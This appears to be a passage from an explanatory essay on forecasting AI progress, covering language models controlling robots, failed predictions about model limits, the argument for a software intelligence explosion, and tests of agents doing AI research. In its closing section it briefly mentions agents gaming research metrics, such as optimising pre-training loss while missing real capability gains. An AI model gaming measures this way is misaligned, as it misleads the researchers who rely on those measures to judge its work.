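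GPT-6 Astra can do more of the work itself. Williams reports that it specifies exactly where the gripper should go, and that it briefly led specialised models, including π0.5, on a robot-control benchmark. It is much better at some movements than others. According to 机器之心, it put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports results from Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models control real two-armed robots. The test has 16 tasks with 30 trials each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials in September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2% in November. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

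Brooks's remark about language now looks too strong, at least for models that train on images and code as well as text. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot software evaluator Playground, ranks language models first and second in its index, ahead of every dedicated robot model. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so robot recordings may have contributed. Still, a doubling in two months suggests a model can get much of what it needs for physical tasks from other kinds of data.

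Speed is a separate problem. GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds between movements. When one developer had it control a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds because the model couldn't keep up. More demonstrations wouldn't fix this delay. A small, fast controller on the robot could handle the movements while the language model decides what to do. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on language models that operate robots, also lists slow internet connections as a cause of delay, but predicts that these limits will be temporary.

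### What the November tests leave out

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2.

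GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and these three tasks account for nearly half of its successes. All three involve hard objects in predictable positions. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The test includes unfamiliar rooms, but only simulated ones, and every model had practised the same kind of task beforehand. It can't show whether a grip that works in the simulator would hold a real wet plate.

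Google DeepMind tested its specialised model, announced on November 10 in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), on production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants. Gasgoo reports in *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) that humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers with a 96% success rate. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while another model kept track of the job.

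凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google hasn't disclosed how many attempts the success rate covers, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. If there were only 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to almost 100%. Metal brackets also keep their shape, and a factory is far more orderly than a home.

Results on other tasks are lower. In Google's laboratory tests, the success rate for closing a toolbox rose from 0% to 93% with the new model, but sweeping rubbish into a dustpan reached only 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that, with the previous version, a robot with five-fingered hands could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36%. The twisting is much the same in both directions, but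 to screw in a bulb, the robot first has to line up the thread, which people do largely by feel.

Playground counts a task as reliable when the best system completes it at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks, the share of reliable tasks rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November, after rising by eight percentage points in the year before. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

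Robots may still be bad at fine contact because they lack a sense of touch, have too few demonstrations, or react too slowly. Researchers could find out by training the same robot on the same light-bulb demonstrations with and without readings from force sensors in its fingers. If the readings helped a lot, the robot had needed a sense of touch. If they helped little but twice as many varied demonstrations helped a lot, it had mainly needed more data.

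## How well can anyone predict which gaps will close?

Brooks's remark that language is unrelated to the hard problems of robotics is one of many confident claims about AI that now look wrong. Others predicted successes that never came. A company deciding whether to pay for ten thousand hours of screen recordings still has to guess whether next year's models will need them, so it helps to know which kinds of forecast have been accurate.

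### Puzzles that models would never solve

Rohit Krishnan's April 2024 essay *What can LLMs never do?* describes simple tasks that GPT-4 and the other leading models failed at. They couldn't play Wordle, solve a sudoku or fill a small grid with crossing words. They also made mistakes in Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Krishnan trained a GPT model on simpler rules that change a single row of 32 cells. It did well on rows of that length but failed on rows of 64 or 96, which suggests that it never learned the rules.

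Krishnan warned that people often mistake missing data for a flaw in how models are built. But Krishnan blamed design for models' failures at Wordle, because the game's rules are easy to find on the web. A model had to produce its answer in a single pass and couldn't go back to fix a mistake. Krishnan concluded that human-like general intelligence would need fundamental changes in architecture.

Reasoning models, which arrived five months later with o1-preview, can go back and fix mistakes. Based on results from other tests, it is very unlikely that the best models still fail Krishnan's puzzles. One step of the Game of Life on an 8-by-8 grid requires 512 look-ups, eight neighbours for each of 64 cells. GPT-5 could do 2,176 steps of addition in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. At the same error rate per step, it would get the whole grid right about 95% of the time. Wordle gives feedback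 after every guess, and GPT-6 Astra usually needs fewer moves than people in games whose rules aren't stated. A model that can run code can also solve a sudoku with a short program, an approach Krishnan already favoured in 2024.

Another of Krishnan's examples has stayed true for longer. A model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" often couldn't name the first woman in space. In 2026 Calderon and colleagues found that leading models still had particular trouble with reversed questions, although reasoning before answering helped them recall many of the facts.

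The week before Krishnan's essay, the programmer Victor Taelin announced that GPTs would "NEVER" solve a puzzle about rearranging a row of symbols by fixed rules. Taelin offered $10,000 to anyone who could disprove this, and someone won the money within a day by writing a better prompt for an existing model. Taelin had judged the puzzle impossible for GPTs before anyone had tried a good enough prompt.

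### Forecasts that came too early

The table compares some other dated forecasts, both gloomy and hopeful, with what has happened since.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI will read scans better than radiologists within five years | 2016 | Hospitals still relied on radiologists in 2021 |
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | 2019 | Tesla had no robotaxi service that year |
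| Matching people on rare facts will take at least a quadrillion parameters | 2022 | Far smaller models now recall much more, though on different tests |
| Developers will have used all high-quality text by 2024 | 2022 | The forecasters moved the date to 2026–2032 |
| Language models can't plan without outside help | 2024 | Gemini 3.1 Pro rivals a leading planning program |
| AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | March 2025 | True at Anthropic, according to its chief executive, but not across the industry |
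| Nobody will solve continual learning within a few years | June 2025 | Still holds |

Optimists have often treated progress on one part of a job as progress on the whole job. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the radiology forecast when networks were quickly getting better at recognising images. But radiologists also compare a scan with the patient's history, discuss it with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. When Elon Musk made the robotaxi forecast, his company's cars could already handle a lot of ordinary driving, but getting them to handle unusual situations took much longer.

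Amodei's forecast about code was wrong mainly about how fast other companies would change.

### Which limits lasted?

Pessimistic claims failed fastest when they came with a clear test and the weakness had a cause that developers could remove, such as having to answer in one pass. A clear test also gives developers something to train on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Most of its measures covered programming and mathematics, so it warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have had the same speed-up.

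The remaining limits mostly involve information a model has no way to get, or attempts that are hard to score. Fixed weights still can't contain last week's change to a company's travel policy. Models still don't reliably learn a house style from examples or gain a lasting skill from a few corrections. Patel's rule in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* is that skills lag where many copies of a model can't replay the same situation. It has also been fairly accurate so far, including on computer use.

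This record makes pessimists look worse at predicting than they were. Claims with a clear test are easier to refute, so a claim that models lack judgement may survive only because nobody knows how to test it. Benchmark designers also choose tasks that current models fail, so many of those failures were always likely to be temporary.

### If AI invents a better way to learn

Forecasters usually ask whether developers will find the data for a particular skill. Forethought's September 2026 essay predicts that AI will make the question much less important by inventing learning methods that need far less data.

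The essay predicts that this will happen in three phases. First, companies keep scaling up models until AI matches people at AI research. Forethought defines this as the point when a company would progress about as fast with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Then a "software intelligence explosion" begins, in which AI rapidly improves AI inside data centres without needing many more chips. Finally, the improved systems learn jobs across the rest of the economy.

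The argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master either game. The Transformer was designed for language and now also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved when people hunted on the savannah, and people now use it to study string theory. A learning method that AI develops on coding and mathematics might also work for expense claims, even if no network trained on coding and mathematics could file one.

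This distinction answers the common objection that trained models generalise badly. But Forethought's examples are all methods that turned out to transfer well, and many other methods transfer poorly. SDPO, for instance, learned mathematics faster than GRPO but did much more damage to the model's other skills. AlphaZero also had the exact rules of each game and could play millions of games against itself, which isn't possible in an office.

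Forethought proposes developing a method on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and awkward government IT systems. This test would catch many methods that transfer badly. It would be less informative about work such as winning a court case, where the result comes months later and nobody can run the case again.

The essay also leaves open how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far. According to the essay, in-context learning will probably help, but models would need to build up a store of internal "thoughts" as they work, instead of a list of words. It also mentions practice on synthetic data and entirely new approaches. Humans show that efficient learning is possible, but not how long it will take to find a way for models to do it.

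### The paradigm tax

When an AI system invents a technique, models don't have the tutorials and examples they had for learning established ones. AI might therefore match human researchers on established methods and then fall behind them on its own inventions. Forethought calls the resources needed to overcome this problem the paradigm tax. Developers could address the problem by having AI write the missing material or by finding ways for models to learn from fewer examples.

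Forethought thinks the tax and the difficulty of producing data better than any human example will slow the explosion but not stop it from accelerating. If each big advance takes two-thirds as long as the one before, the first three might take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If the tax makes every step 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so each is still shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long as without these obstacles.

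The conclusion changes if the tax grows, which might happen if new methods move further and further from anything people have written about. If the tax multiplied the length of the first step by 1.5, the second by 2.25 and the third by 3.375, each step would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought expects the tax to shrink as AI gets better at learning from little data. That's plausible, but it assumes early success at learning from little data, which is what the explosion is supposed to produce.

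Computing power may be a bigger problem. Some inventions help only in very large training runs, so a company with a fixed number of chips might miss them. Suppose each doubling of research effort has so far doubled software efficiency 1.5 times. Better AI would then add enough research effort to make the next advance come sooner. If a lack of new chips halved that figure to 0.75, each round of improvement would bring less than the last. Forethought accepts that this could "very plausibly" block an explosion, but counts it as a shortage of computing power, not of data.

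Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that growth in computing power probably doesn't inflate companies' figures for algorithmic progress much, because companies seem to measure that progress every few months. How often they measure it is a guess, since their methods are private, and Davidson asks them to publish the data needed to check it.

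Forethought's claim that software progress doesn't depend on more data should also be treated with caution. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found in an experiment that newer datasets improved small models much more than newer training recipes did. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) argues that this needn't hold AI back, because the gains came mainly from better filtering and synthetic data. On this view, machine learning researchers could do that work without expertise in other subjects, so an AI doing research could too. The argument is good for web text but weaker for practice tasks, which often require experts in the job.

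### Can AI do the research yet?

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested something close to what Forethought's argument requires. They asked agents to invent a training method as good as SDPO, which the models had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best attempts achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement. This result is early and covers only one target, and a company could spend far more on the search.

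*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents differently, by giving them the main research question from each of two unpublished papers, six days to work on it and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the researchers may have preferred their own way of answering the question, but the agents clearly failed.

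OpenAI reports better results on shorter work. Its agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). An agent that completes nearly half of such research tasks can save researchers a lot of time and still be unable to replace them.

### A thousand people for four months

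For the last phase, Forethought estimates that 1,000 people could record about 300 years of experience of one job in four months. If the economy has about 1,000 kinds of job, recording them all would take a million people. Paying each of them $5,000 would cost $5 billion, which probably wouldn't be a serious obstacle for the largest technology companies.

Three hundred years of recorded work would be plenty for a system that learns as efficiently as a person, since few jobs take people more than a few years to learn. But adding more people doesn't make the recordings cover a longer period. Accountants who record their work from March to June will miss the close of a financial year that ends in December. If a thousand teachers record their lessons over the same months, the recordings won't show which pupils still understand fractions two years later.

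Some jobs also don't have 1,000 people to record. If all forty employees who use ExpenseFlow took part for four months, they would produce about 13 years of recordings, most of it unrelated to expenses. Forethought acknowledges this and expects AI to shadow the person who does a specialised job, as an apprentice would. Learning that way would take longer and need an employer's permission.

### Would companies share their data?

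Many companies depend on knowledge that their competitors don't have. If an insurer lets an AI company train on its records, the resulting model may help every other insurer, so refusing is the sensible choice today.

Forethought first answers that AI companies could offer a very high price for data. One company's data might create value across the economy, so an AI company could pay the owner, perhaps in shares, more than the owner expected to earn from it. Competition could also encourage sales. If five insurers have similar records and an AI company needs only one set, the first to sell will get the best price. But an owner with unique records can hold out for more, and some chief executives would rather keep running their own business. Forethought also expects these offers after AI has become far more capable, so they would do little to fill today's gaps.

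Forethought has more confidence in exclusive deals, in which the AI company trains a model on one customer's data and lets only that customer use the model. The customer keeps its advantage, but the AI company can't combine the data with anyone else's, so learning is slower. The customer also has to trust the AI company to keep its promise, and employees may refuse to record the work that would train their replacement.

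According to the essay, competition will probably overcome much of this resistance, because a company that refuses AI will struggle once a rival has adopted it. The essay's guess that AI could automate most work within a year of the explosion applies only to competitive industries. A tax office or a court has no competitors, so it has much less reason to adopt AI quickly.

### The pace of organisations

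In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but think organisations will set the pace of its effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years. They don't treat that delay as permanent, and want to study how to make testing faster without making it less safe.

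Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly for good reasons. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate during development but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the problem.

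Slow adoption can also keep data scarce. If a hospital takes five years to let an agent handle its records, the agent goes five years without the corrections that would show where it goes wrong. Forethought's plan for agents to learn jobs depends on access to workplaces, so slow adoption would delay learning as well as use.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They cite the two rejected papers, which came from their own evaluation project. Those results come from a single round of tests, so they show a large gap but not whether it is growing. AI has also improved at open-ended work, for example on the benchmark of paid freelance projects. The gap may still be growing if progress in mathematics is even faster, but progress on two such different scales is hard to compare.

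### Why Patel changed sides

In November 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel also expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away.

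Mathematics was a major reason. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In October 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions in mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method improves its models, so it could benefit from an agent that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas. Patel cites Douglas's view that researchers could have invented the Transformer two years earlier from ideas that already existed.

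Patel also uses evidence from inside AI companies. METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reports that Claude led over 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer. The METR finding is the strongest of these, since the OpenAI figure measures what researchers used, not what they achieved.

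In replies to critics, Patel still said that current models were worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 couldn't work as a video editor. Patel's new forecast depends on narrow progress in AI research producing better general learners.

### Erdil's longer forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that narrow progress will speed up further progress so strongly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of an explosion driven by software alone within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the *AI 2027* forecast, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

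Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree most about how far AI could improve with a fixed supply of chips and human data. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence that improvements would keep leading to further improvements for long. Kokotajlo expects full automation of AI research to speed up progress so much that weaknesses such as poor sample efficiency soon disappear.

### What the companies measure

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research and development as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reports that Google's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady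 rate.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior figure at Google DeepMind, seemed to give a different account in late November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because if other sources of progress are getting harder to exploit, AI could contribute a lot while only keeping the overall rate of progress steady.

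*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict unseen code after pretraining alone. A measure of prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Bigger models and more training data also reduce this error, so the change doesn't show that AI caused the speed-up. It also doesn't show that the models need less data to learn, as Forethought's argument requires.

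### Where the forecasts part

Patel disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about whether checkable tasks cover enough of AI research. Patel thinks they do, because a researcher can measure how well a model predicts new text or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar game. A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the difficulty lies in finding measures that models can't game. An agent that tried only to reduce pre-training loss, a measure of prediction error, could also miss improvements in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

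Forecasters disagree about whether AI's discoveries will keep speeding up the next ones, even if AI can do this research well. Patel and Kokotajlo think this is likely, and Forethought thinks data shortages won't prevent it. Erdil thinks a lack of chips and new human data could stop it early. Tests of AI agents as researchers so far provide little evidence on this disagreement, because the agents have not yet made the kind of discovery that would start the process.

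Forethought also assumes that a better learning method would work where feedback is slow and nobody can repeat an attempt. The Transformer's success in many fields is encouraging, but those fields had large datasets. Progress in mathematics is even weaker evidence about learning from a single year in a sales team, because software can check thousands of mathematical attempts in a day.

The dates also refer to different events. Patel's 2030 is when AI could match the best experts, while Erdil's 2040 is when it could fully automate work. Kapoor and colleagues focus mainly on how long society takes to change. So in 2030 an AI system could be capable of handling every expense claim, and in 2035 a company could still be deciding whether to let it submit them.
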